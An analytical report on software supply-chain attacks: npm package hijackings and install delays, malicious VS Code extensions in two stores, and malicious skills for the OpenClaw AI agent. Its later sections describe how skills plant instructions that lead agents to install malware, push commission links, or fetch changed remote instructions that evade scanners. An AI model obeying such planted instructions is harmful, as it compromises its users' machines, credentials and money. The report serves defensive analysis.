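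By 2026, malicious packages in the worst attacks often had valid provenance. The TanStack versions had it, as did the ten malicious versions described in Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The first malicious version of keyv was also released through trusted publishing. Databricks found that the most popular packages hit in the August wave had all been republished from compromised build environments. In each case the provenance record accurately showed that the usual system had built the package.

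Trusted publishing can also have flaws. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a weakness involving slugs, the short names that identify a project in a web address. The packages had about 10 million downloads. Trusted publishing is still worthwhile on balance, because it removes a token that attackers could steal from a laptop, but it makes the security of the build system more important.

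npm made a different kind of change with version 12, which came out on July 8, 2026. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), it no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project has approved them. Since only 2.2% of packages have such scripts, the inconvenience should be limited. The potential benefit is large. Databricks found that 78% of hijacked versions had added or changed an install script.

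ChainDrop still spread by install script a month later, presumably because many people used older versions or other package managers. Attackers can also put malicious code in the part of the package that runs when a program uses it, as the makers of indexed-btree did. That gives defenders a little more time, but the code may still run with the user's full rights.

### A waiting period before new versions install

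The simplest control is to wait before installing a new version. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own package manager, added a setting for this in September 2025, and npm, pip and most of their rivals had done the same by early 2026. In July 2026 Dependabot began waiting three days by default, except for security fixes (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

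If a malicious version has an exposure time *T* and users wait for a time *w*, attackers can reach those users only during what is left:

$$\text{remaining exposure} = \max(0,\ T - w)$$

The table applies this to known attacks. Most of the exposure times come from daniakash's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*.

| Attack | Exposure time | Left after a 1-day wait | Left after 3 days | Left after 7 days |
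|---|---|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug (2025) | 2 hours | None | None | None |
| axios (2026) | 3 to 4 hours | None | None | None |
| Solana web3.js (2024) | 5 hours | None | None | None |
| Ultralytics (2024) | 1 to 2 days | Up to 1 day | None | None |
| torchtriton (2022) | 5 days | 4 days | 2 days | None |
| XZ Utils (2024) | 34 days | 33 days | 31 days | 27 days |
| event-stream (2018) | 2 months | Almost all | Almost all | Almost all |
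| Password stealer on PyPI (2021–2024) | Over 3 years | Almost all | Almost all | Almost all |

Even a one-day wait would have stopped the hijackings of the most widely used packages. None of these waits would have helped much against XZ, event-stream or an obscure package that nobody was examining.

Daniakash, a software developer, reviewed 21 well-known incidents and concluded that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, shortened two and missed eight. Several of these incidents don't really test whether a wait works. Five of the eight misses, including the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, weren't malicious packages in a registry. Three of the 11 counted as blocked were attacks on GitHub Actions, ready-made build steps that projects fetch outside their package manager. A fourth, on the Ledger Connect Kit, reached apps through a loader that always fetched the latest code while the app was running,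 so a setting in npm couldn't have delayed it. Excluding these nine and XZ, which spread through Linux distributions, a wait would have fully blocked seven of the remaining 11 incidents.

That is lower than the figure supporters of waiting usually give. William Woodruff, who made the best-known case for waiting, found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week, according to Nesbitt. GitHub also cites a review of 21 incidents, but it appears to be the same one, so it adds no independent support. These samples contain only attacks that somebody discovered and publicised. They probably overrepresent quick discoveries, since a quiet attack on a minor package may never become widely known.

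Paterson also raises a moral objection to waiting in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, arguing that it works only because other people install the new version first and get hacked. If everyone waited a week, attacks might take a week longer to discover. This objection is partly right. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was using a system that already contained it, although people who run Debian's unstable version have at least volunteered to try new software first.

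But many malicious packages can be discovered without anyone falling victim to them. Socket, which scans new packages, flagged the malicious axios version about six minutes after its publication, according to the blogger Heffner. A scanner can do this no matter how long users wait to install a new version.

Waiting can also protect people who don't wait, if the attack is a worm. Suppose each infected publisher infects three others before the registry removes the malicious versions, so the worm spreads quickly. If 70% of publishers wait long enough to avoid it, each infection leads to only 0.9 new ones on average, and the worm dies out. In that case, those who wait are not free-riding, because they don't pass the infection on.

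Attackers will adapt if waiting becomes common. An expert quoted by ReversingLabs, another security company, predicts that they could write code that does nothing suspicious for two weeks. This would be harder, since the code would have to get past scanners for the whole period and the real maintainer would have more time to notice an unexpected release. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, so attackers can't get around the wait by adding malware to a version that users already trust.

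The everyday inconvenience of delaying downloads seems bearable. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes how Jurković imposed a seven-day wait on one company's downloads. The wait blocked 71 downloads in the first twelve days, and all those Jurković checked were harmless. Delaying a security fix would be more serious, because attackers may start using a flaw within hours of its announcement. Tools therefore need an exception for urgent fixes, and someone has to decide which fixes qualify.

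*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had turned on Dependabot's optional delay in the ten months to April 2026. Paterson would rather have the registry hold every release for a few days, as Debian does, while scanners examine it and the maintainers get a notice that it's coming. gem.coop, a small alternative registry for Ruby, already offers a 48-hour version of this. Holding every release would be a large change for npm, where developers are used to publishing fixes within minutes, but it would also cover people who have never heard of the Dependabot setting.

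A waiting period for new package releases can fail because of a setup mistake. Nx, a widely used set of tools for building software, had set a seven-day wait, but in May 2026 one of its contributors installed a malicious dependency that was 77 minutes old. The project's version of pnpm predated the setting and ignored it. A week later, attackers used credentials stolen in that infection to help publish a malicious version of the project's code editor extension.

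## Code editor extensions: one format in two stores

Attackers published that malicious extension, Nx Console, in two stores within minutes. Microsoft runs one of them, the Visual Studio Marketplace, for its code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, runs the other, Open VSX. Both stores distribute the same kind of file, and many publishers upload the same extension to both, so the two stores are much more comparable than Google Play and the open web.

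An editor extension might add a colour theme, support for a programming language or an AI agent. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, an extension can do anything the editor itself can, including reading and changing files, running other programs and connecting to the internet. Browser extensions have to list the permissions they need, but a malicious colour theme for VS Code can steal passwords without asking for any.

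### Why there are two stores

Anyone can build an editor from VS Code's open-source code, as the makers of the AI editor Cursor did, but Microsoft's terms reserve its extension store for its own products. Other editors needed another source of extensions, so the software company TypeFox contributed the Open VSX store to the Eclipse Foundation. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX graduates to mature phase* reports more than 600 million downloads a month.

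The two stores differ mainly in how much they check extensions before anyone reports a problem. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) describes several rounds of scanning, with security engineers reviewing suspicious results. Until 2026, Open VSX relied mainly on investigating reports, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*.

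| Control | Visual Studio Marketplace | Open VSX |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher checks | Optional badge for a proven domain and six months of good standing | Signed agreement; publishers can claim a namespace |
| Before listing | Antivirus scan; blocks on leaked passwords and lookalike names | Little until 2026, then automated checks |
| Further detection | Test run in a sandbox, repeat scans, user reports | Mainly reports |
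| Email to the publisher about each new version | Yes | No, as of May 2026 |
| Malware already installed | VS Code uninstalls it | Depends on the editor's maker |

Some differences between the stores are unrelated to these controls. Microsoft has far more money and staff. Its store is also the default choice for publishers, and a publisher who lists an extension only there may leave its name free for an impostor on Open VSX. The users differ too, though probably less than on Android. People who use Cursor get their extensions from Open VSX because of the editor they chose, not because they were looking for riskier software.

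### How many malicious extensions each store has had

Microsoft reported in June 2025 that it had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110. It gave no total for the store, but *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) analysed 52,880 VS Code extensions. The 110 removals, made in less than half a year, equal about 0.2% of that number.

The same study found 26 extensions (0.05%) that at least four antivirus engines flagged, with 385,408 installs between them. At least one engine flagged 835 extensions. The study also found 2,620 extensions with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, which together had 52 million installs.

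There is no comparable survey of Open VSX. In *VSMEx*, Zhauniarovich and Alachkar describe a data set of malicious extensions and note that nobody had previously kept a public one up to date, but their data set follows Microsoft's removal lists. The evidence on Open VSX consists mostly of security companies' reports on individual campaigns.

### GlassWorm

The best-known of these campaigns is GlassWorm, which Koi Security reported on October 18, 2025. It started after developers made the common mistake of leaving publishing tokens in public code repositories. The security company Wiz found exposed tokens for both stores, according to The Hacker News (2025). Attackers used some of the Open VSX tokens to publish malicious extensions.

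The malware hid its code in invisible text characters, which looked like blank space to a person reading the file. It retrieved more code through transactions on the Solana blockchain, which a hosting company can't take down like an ordinary server. ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) lists the malware's targets as cryptocurrency wallets and accounts on GitHub, npm and Open VSX. The attackers could use a stolen publishing account to infect more extensions.

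Koi called GlassWorm a self-propagating worm. The Eclipse Foundation disagreed in its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), because the malware stole credentials but did not spread by itself. The distinction affects how fast an attack can spread. Shai-Hulud published infected npm packages automatically, whereas GlassWorm's operators apparently had to use each stolen account themselves.

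teiss' *Self-spreading ‘GlassWorm’ targets VS Code extensions in a major supply chain attack* (2025) reports that seven malicious extensions appeared on Open VSX and then one on Microsoft's store. Seven to one looks like strong evidence in Microsoft's favour. But the attackers could only use the tokens they had found, so the eight extensions are closer to a single event than to eight independent tests of the stores.

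The reported 35,800 downloads are also unreliable. The Eclipse Foundation said bots and the attackers' efforts to look popular had inflated the number. That is plausible, but the foundation has an interest in a low count, as Koi has in a high one, and it gave no corrected figure.

Removing each batch of malicious extensions evidently did not stop GlassWorm's operators. The foundation removed the extensions, revoked the tokens and declared the incident closed on October 21, but by November 10 GlassWorm was back on Open VSX in three more extensions with over 10,000 downloads. Almost a year later, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) described two malicious colour themes from a GlassWorm-linked group, with thousands of installs across both stores.

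### Nx Console, the same attack on both stores

The Nx Console attack of May 18, 2026, is a better test because the same malicious version reached both stores at almost the same time. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) gives the publisher's timeline.

| | Visual Studio Marketplace | Open VSX |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious version arrived (UTC) | 12:30 | 12:30; live at 12:33 after a scan |
| Publisher received an email | 12:36 | Never |
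| Version removed | 12:48 | 13:09 |
| Time available | About 18 minutes | About 36 minutes |
| Recorded reach | 28 installs | 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses |

Neither store's automated checks stopped the extension, which contained only code to fetch the main malware. The attackers had hidden that malware in Nx's GitHub repository. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) found that the malware downloaded and ran within seconds of a developer opening a project.

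Microsoft's advantage came from a routine email. A maintainer who wasn't expecting a release saw it and withdrew the version 11 minutes later, but only then thought of Open VSX. Hsu describes the exposure on Open VSX as three times as long, but this counts Microsoft's exposure from when the email arrived. Counted from the upload, the exposure on Open VSX was about twice as long. If the email had arrived while the maintainer was asleep, Microsoft's store might have had no advantage.

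The recorded install counts are probably far too low. Nx's own software counted about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. One installation can be activated more than once, but Microsoft's figure may also leave out automatic updates, which is how most existing users would have received that version. Open VSX's count could also be too low, because one download can supply many people if an editor's maker keeps a copy on its own servers.

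Even one installation can do serious damage. An employee of GitHub, which Microsoft owns, installed the malicious version of Nx Console, and the attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. The publisher's badge did not prevent this. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* notes that Nx Console was verified and had 2.2 million installs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) advises organisations to allow only approved developer tools and, where security needs are high, to turn off automatic updates.

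### Cruder malware on Microsoft's store

A stolen account at a trusted publisher is hard for any store to detect, but Microsoft has also missed much easier cases. Tech Monitor describes two extensions containing ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. One was uploaded in October 2024 and the other almost four months later, in February 2025.

In November 2025 another extension with ransomware features got into the store, even though its developer had left the decryption tools and keys in the package. Microsoft at first ignored the researcher who reported it, according to TechRadar. BleepingComputer, a security news site, suggested that someone may have uploaded the extension to test the store's review.

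Stricter enforcement can also remove legitimate extensions. In February 2025 Microsoft removed Material Theme – Free, which had nearly four million installs, banned its developer and uninstalled it from users' editors. SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* reports that Microsoft reversed the decision two weeks later and apologised. The ability to uninstall malware remotely is valuable, but it makes false alarms much more disruptive.

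### The fake Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, Cursor users who installed or updated Anthropic's Claude Code extension could receive a malicious copy. It tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in remotely. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the backdoor failed on most machines because the malware lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on remote login. The malware still added the attacker's key, set itself to keep running and sent out details about the computer.

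Cursor's investigation found that Open VSX had never held the malware, contrary to earlier reports. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) had said that its copy came from Open VSX, and Markovic (2026), in *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, repeated the claim.

Cursor takes extensions from Open VSX but delivers copies of them from its own cache. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces an attack on this cache to Fireworks, an outside company that ran and trained AI models for Cursor. Fireworks had exposed an access key, which the attacker used to copy records of coding agents' sessions. Some of those records contained other credentials. After several more steps, the attacker could place files directly in the cache. The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimates that at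 most 5,000 users received one.

No check at Open VSX could have prevented this, because the attacker replaced the file after it left the store. The natural defence is to check the file's signature on the user's computer, which VS Code does by default when it installs an extension from Microsoft's store.

The confusion can also distort incident counts. For Nx Console, The Hacker News had made the opposite mistake and reported that the Open VSX version was unaffected. A tally based on first reports would have wrongly attributed one attack to Open VSX and missed another.

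However, Open VSX's own systems have had a serious weakness. In May 2025, Koi researchers reported a flaw in its automated publishing that could have allowed unauthorised uploads. The flaw was not fully fixed until June 24, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* (2025). The foundation found no sign that anyone had exploited it, but deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution.

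### Open VSX's new checks

After GlassWorm, the Eclipse Foundation shortened the default lifetime of publishing tokens and began building checks that run before an extension is listed. These checks look for impersonated names, leaked passwords and known malicious code, and can hold a suspicious upload for human review. The foundation planned to monitor new uploads in February 2026 without blocking any, then start enforcing the checks in March. The three-minute scan of Nx Console in May suggests that at least part of the system was working by then.

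The foundation has not published a measured effect, and the campaigns since March are not encouraging. Pluto Security (2026) listed 58 suspect versions published between June 26 and 30, with familiar names and details copied from the real extensions. It found direct signs of the malware in 43. In August, *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reported 77 counterfeit extensions that contacted the same domain. Of these, 19 collected information about developers' code repositories and build systems. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* (2026) puts the wider group of lookalikes at 150.

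The new checks were supposed to catch impersonation, among other problems. But these counts include only the extensions that got through, and the checks may have stopped many more. The February trial should have shown how many uploads the checks would have blocked and how many of those were legitimate, so the foundation may already have the figures needed to judge them.

Publishers can help prevent counterfeits by claiming their extension names on both stores. Gooding (2026), in *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign*, reports that Open VSX unblocked three names that impostors had used, so that the real publishers could claim them.

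### How much safer Microsoft's store is

The evidence favours Microsoft's store but doesn't support a single figure for the difference. Microsoft's store is probably substantially safer from impostors, because it blocks lookalike names and most well-known publishers already own their names there. The counterfeits of summer 2026 appeared on Open VSX. But part of Microsoft's advantage comes from publishers going to its store first, which Open VSX could not change just by hiring more reviewers.

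In the only close comparison of a trusted publisher being taken over, users of Microsoft's store were exposed for about half as long as users of the other store. The exposure was shorter because of an automated email, which a store with much less money could also afford to send. Microsoft's more expensive scanning made no difference in that case.

Researchers could get a better estimate by following extensions that the same publishers list in both stores. For each extension, they could count the malicious versions in each store and the hours those versions stayed available. This would hold publisher and product constant, and researchers could start from the stores' own lists of malicious extensions. Comparing the number of victims would be harder until both stores count automatic updates and exclude bots.

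## ClawHub: a marketplace for agent skills before and after screening

ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands, change files and send data over the internet. Like Open VSX, ClawHub added most of its checks after attackers had found it. It did almost no checking when OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, and began screening skills that February. Several groups counted its malicious skills before and after screening began, so their counts offer a rough test of what happens when an open catalogue becomes a curated one.

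### How a malicious skill does harm

An OpenClaw agent reads a skill's instructions when a task seems to call for them, then follows them using whatever access it has. Any code in the skill runs with the user's privileges (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*). OpenClaw users have to set up a sandbox themselves, whereas phone apps run in one by default.

The first wave of attacks usually tricked users into installing malware from an outside website. A skill was advertised as a way to summarise YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet, and its professional-looking documentation falsely listed the malware as a program the skill needed to work. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that contained almost no code, so no antivirus engine flagged it. It directed Mac users to a version of Atomic Stealer,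 which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

The user or the agent may carry out the installation. A cautious person might wonder why a finance tool needs an unknown program, but an agent with permission to run commands may treat it as a normal part of setup.

A few skills worked differently, according to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). Two tools for prediction markets appeared to do what they promised, but also gave an attacker control of the computer. A supposed weather tool read the agent's configuration file, which can hold keys to other services, and sent the contents to an outside address, a kind of theft that doesn't require the user to install anything else.

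### The audits of February 2026

Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 (11.9%) malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, because they used nearly identical tactics. The campaign included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools and 29 skills with names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program.

Koi's finding that 11.9% of skills were malicious mostly reflects one attacker repeatedly uploading the same malware. Without the ClawHavoc uploads, Koi would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. VirusTotal analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills at about the same time and linked 314 malicious ones to a single account. Both reports list the same malware files, so they probably describe largely the same skills. Closing that account might have removed most of the malware then known on ClawHub.

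Other early estimates varied widely. Unit 42 cites the antivirus company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed. In *Technical Report*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at Snyk, a company that sells security tools to developers, confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or 1.9%. At least eight of these were still on ClawHub when the researchers published.

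The Snyk sample also included skills from Skills.sh, which may explain part of the gap. How alarming the results look also depends on what is counted. The same researchers found critical security flaws in 13.4% of the skills, about seven times the share with a confirmed payload.

All these companies sell protection against malware, and Koi introduced its own skill scanner in the post that reported the audit. But Koi also named all 341 skills and said a researcher had validated every finding, which makes its count easier to check than most vendors' figures. Neither Koi nor VirusTotal established how many people followed the malicious instructions, so the number of compromised computers is unknown.

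### How the screening works

The February reports prompted ClawHub to have VirusTotal scan published skills and to add a review system of its own, ClawScan. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, later contributed a third scanner, and ClawHub announced that partnership on June 1. Koc and colleagues describe the process as it stood at about that time:

1. A publisher uploads a skill or links to its source.
2. Three scanners examine it. Static analysis looks for risky patterns in the text and code, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files. VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of web addresses. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess what the instructions would allow an agent to do.
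3. ClawScan combines the results with information about the skill's origin and any earlier moderation, and gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model produced 99.6% of the verdicts.
4. ClawHub adds a "Skill Card" that documents the skill, then publishes it in the catalogue.

ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it judges malicious and advises users to review those it judges suspicious before trusting them. It also plans to sign approved skills, but had not started when the researchers described the process.

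### Three scanners that rarely agree

On May 31, 2026, ClawHub had 67,453 public skills with a verdict. ClawScan classified 206 of them as malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 as suspicious (37.8%). Koc and colleagues published the verdicts and the scanners' results.

| Flagged by | All skills | Skills judged suspicious | Skills judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
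| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| None of the three | 47.2% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

More than half of all skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 468 (0.69%) were flagged by all three. If the scanners had flagged skills independently, each at its own rate, all three would have flagged about 0.25%.

The data suggest that a skill flagged by all three is not necessarily dangerous. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the skills that ClawScan judged malicious, so at most 14 of the 468 skills flagged by all three received that verdict. ClawScan judged the rest, at least 97%, suspicious or clean.

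The scanners disagree mainly because they look for different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware, and SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent a lot of power. One skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because the skill openly describes what it does. ClawScan flagged a remote control skill for Roku televisions as suspicious because it included poorly disclosed ways for others to send commands, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had written it.

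Fifty of the 206 malicious skills had no scanner flags, and ClawScan judged them by their origin, metadata and moderation record. Checking who published a skill may therefore catch some attacks that its contents don't reveal. But nobody has published a human check of these verdicts, and some of the 50 could be mistakes.

The large group of suspicious skills is a bigger obstacle to measuring how much malware ClawHub contains. If only 1% of them were malicious, they would add 255 to the 206 already counted as malicious and more than double the rate. Users can also easily ignore a warning that appears on over a third of the catalogue. Koc and colleagues, several of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, explicitly decline to estimate how common malicious skills are.

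### Why the malicious rate fell

Between the first audit and the end of May, the share of ClawHub skills judged malicious fell from 11.9% to 0.3%. For comparison, Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET, another antivirus company, analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of the year.

| Count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
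|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, ClawHub and Skills.sh | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, May 31 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| ESET, agent skills in general | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |

Growth alone could account for most of the fall in the share of malicious skills. ClawHub had almost 24 times as many skills in May as in the first audit, so if the number of malicious skills had stayed at 341, their share would have dropped to 0.5% without any screening. The number fell by only 40%, to 206. But malicious skills could have multiplied as fast as the marketplace grew, which would have meant about 8,000 of them by May. Screening may have prevented that, as may the departure of one very active attacker.

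The two counts also used different methods. Koi had a researcher validate its findings, while ClawHub relied on an automated verdict. Even results from the same scanner changed. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it scanned in data from about March, compared with 7.7% at the end of May. The mix of skills had changed, but such a large drop in under three months suggests the scanner, or the way ClawHub recorded the scanner's results, had changed too.

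Removals also affect the comparison. The May data cover only the latest versions of skills that were public on that day. A malicious skill that ClawHub deleted in April doesn't appear, even if hundreds of people had installed it. Deleting it helped by ending the exposure, but the 0.3% doesn't measure how long the exposure had lasted.

ESET's rate is almost the same as ClawHub's, although ESET's sample was more than ten times the size of ClawHub's catalogue and so must have come mostly from elsewhere. The similarity is some reason to doubt that screening had made ClawHub unusually clean. But ESET called only 2.8% of skills suspicious, against ClawHub's 37.8%, so the two clearly used different standards.

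Screening probably made it harder to repeat ClawHavoc on the same scale, because a scanner that recognises one copy of a skill can easily recognise 300 more. It is impossible to tell from these counts how much of the fall screening caused. ClawHub could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many uploads it has blocked and how many times malicious skills were downloaded before it removed them.

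### Flagged skills in three marketplaces

Scanner flags suggested much more danger than the malicious verdicts did. Holzbauer and colleagues report that in March 2026 the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. If flag rates were a reliable measure of danger, ClawHub would be the most dangerous of the three, although it reviewed uploads and Skills.sh did not.

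The ranking mostly reflects differences between the scanners. When the researchers ran the same Cisco scanner on two of the marketplaces, it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh. ClawHub's skills also contained more for scanners to flag, because 44% of them included scripts, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere.

When the researchers checked 2,887 flagged skills against their GitHub projects, only 15 still looked suspicious. They had sampled the skills from those that both the Cisco scanner and their own classifier, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 model, had rated as high risk. A language model then compared each skill with its project's documentation and code. This context can explain behavior that looks alarming by itself, such as deleting files in a project for managing backups.

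Those 15 make up 0.52% of the flagged pairs, not of all skills, so the figure can't be compared with ClawHub's 0.3%. If the same share of all 8,153 high-risk pairs found before sampling were suspicious, there would be about 42 suspicious pairs from a collection of 238,180 skills. Any malicious skills that the scanners missed would add to that number.

The check also left out ClawHub, because its skills have no GitHub project, so it can't show that ClawHub's 25,504 suspicious skills are harmless. Even for the other marketplaces, the language model received only excerpts of each project, and the 15 pairs don't include every skill that fitted its project poorly. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and considered all of them benign. That is reassuring, but if one flagged project in ten were malicious, a sample of 18 would still have about a 15% chance of containing no malicious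 ones.

The method is cheap enough for marketplaces to use, at about $24 for the whole sample, or roughly a cent per pair. A false alarm reduces trust in the publisher and distracts the user, so spending a cent to remove one seems worthwhile.

### What ClawHub's screening missed

Unit 42 looked for malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main defences, and found five that ClawHub had not blocked. Fadilpašić (2026) covered the findings in late June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

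Two of the five posed as assistants for traders on Macs and led users to a program that stole data. They used the same kind of false requirement as ClawHavoc, with a new server and different malware. One had passed ClawHub's automated audit and the other had no verdict. The failure to flag either was serious, because more than 300 skills had used that pattern in the campaign that led ClawHub to introduce screening.

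A third skill contained an abnormally large file, a kind that some scanners skip. The skill delivered the same malware as the February campaign, from the same server. The security company JFrog had publicly disclosed it in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. Better scanning would have helped, and so would a response from ClawHub to JFrog's disclosure.

The other two skills worked without installing malware. One, money-radar, presented itself as an adviser on banks and brokerages for people in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It told the agent to fetch a list of products from the publisher's server before answering and to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price.

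An antivirus engine has little to detect in either case, because the harm comes from ordinary instructions that serve the publisher at someone else's expense. Money-radar is also harder to classify than a password stealer, because many human advisers earn commissions and some of its recommendations may have been good. But the user would need to know about the commission to judge the recommendations, which the agent presented as expert advice.

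After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub deleted them all and banned the accounts. These five misses don't give a failure rate, because Unit 42 didn't say how many skills it had examined or how many attacks ClawHub had stopped. Unit 42's findings also aren't fully independent of the February audit, because its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, now sells Koi's product.

### Skills that change after listing

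The largest reported case of skills that became harmful after listing was on Skills.sh, which delivers skills from GitHub without reviewing them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills that appeared on July 5, 2026, as exact copies of those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On July 11, the publisher of the copies added setup instructions that led agents to run a program that stole passwords and access keys.

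The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. The harmful instructions were in a second document, which the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip. Splitting a skill into several files is normal because it spares the agent from reading everything at once, but a reviewer who reads only the main file will miss an attack like this.

By August 2, Skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. This total doesn't measure the number of victims, because the skills referred to one another and one person could install several. If each user installed six, the total would represent about 283,000 installations of the set, which is consistent with the nearly 300,000 installs shown for some individual skills. Repeat and automated installs would make the number of people lower still. The malware also ran only if the agent followed the setup instructions or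 installed the altered software. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

The install counts are surprisingly high. Of the 62,219 skills on Skills.sh for which Holzbauer and colleagues had scan results earlier in the year, only 755 had more than 1,000 installs. The marketplace had grown since then, but it would be remarkable for a newly created imitation to approach 300,000 installs in four weeks without some inflation. Even false counts help an attacker, because high numbers put a skill on the trending list, where these skills appeared several times in July.

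The same publisher also put two packages with similar malware on PyPI. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the harmful skills lasted 22 days. Neither catalogue reviews items before listing them, so prior approval can't explain the difference. Many outside scanners watch new PyPI releases, and they were looking for malicious code in a familiar format, whereas few were watching for a harmful sentence in a skill's setup guide.

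Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. ClawHub would have been better placed to stop this change because it hosts its skills and can scan each new version. Zenity (2026) says it found dozens of malicious skills in public registries, including another with over 250,000 installs that had gone undetected for several months. Zenity announced these findings alongside its own new scanning service, which runs each skill in an isolated environment and monitors what the agent does.

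Hosting a skill's files doesn't help if the skill refers to a web page that its publisher controls. The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless test skill, which passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). AIR got the skill listed in popular marketplaces, advertised it, and later changed a web page that its instructions linked to. The skill's own files didn't need to change, so scanning them again would have found nothing new.

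AIR, which sells security products, says that by its own count the skill reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, looked for independent evidence and found the original submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub. Those records support AIR's account of how the skill got in, but they can't confirm how far it spread. Because the skill was advertised, its reach is also a poor guide to how far an unknown skill would spread without advertising.

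A marketplace could refuse any skill that takes instructions from outside, much as Chrome requires extensions to include all their code in the reviewed package. This would have stopped both AIR's test and money-radar. But many legitimate skills send the agent to a service's current documentation, and copying that documentation into the skill would leave users with outdated instructions. A less strict rule would let a skill fetch information but require the agent to ask the user before running any command it finds there. The agent has to enforce this rule, because a marketplace can't know what a page will contain after the review.

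### Skills in late 2026

Malicious skills were still getting through in the autumn. The security company Acronis counted more than 575 malicious skills, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. That is more than twice ClawHub's 206 and well below the 824 that Koi had found by mid-February, but the three counts come from different groups, so they don't show a trend.

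In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew on an analysis of 35,878 skills. The sample included only skills that somebody had submitted, so the share that were malicious wouldn't necessarily match the share on ClawHub or any other marketplace. Hidden instructions are a particular problem for ClawHub because nearly every verdict there comes from a language model, which can assess only the instructions it receives.

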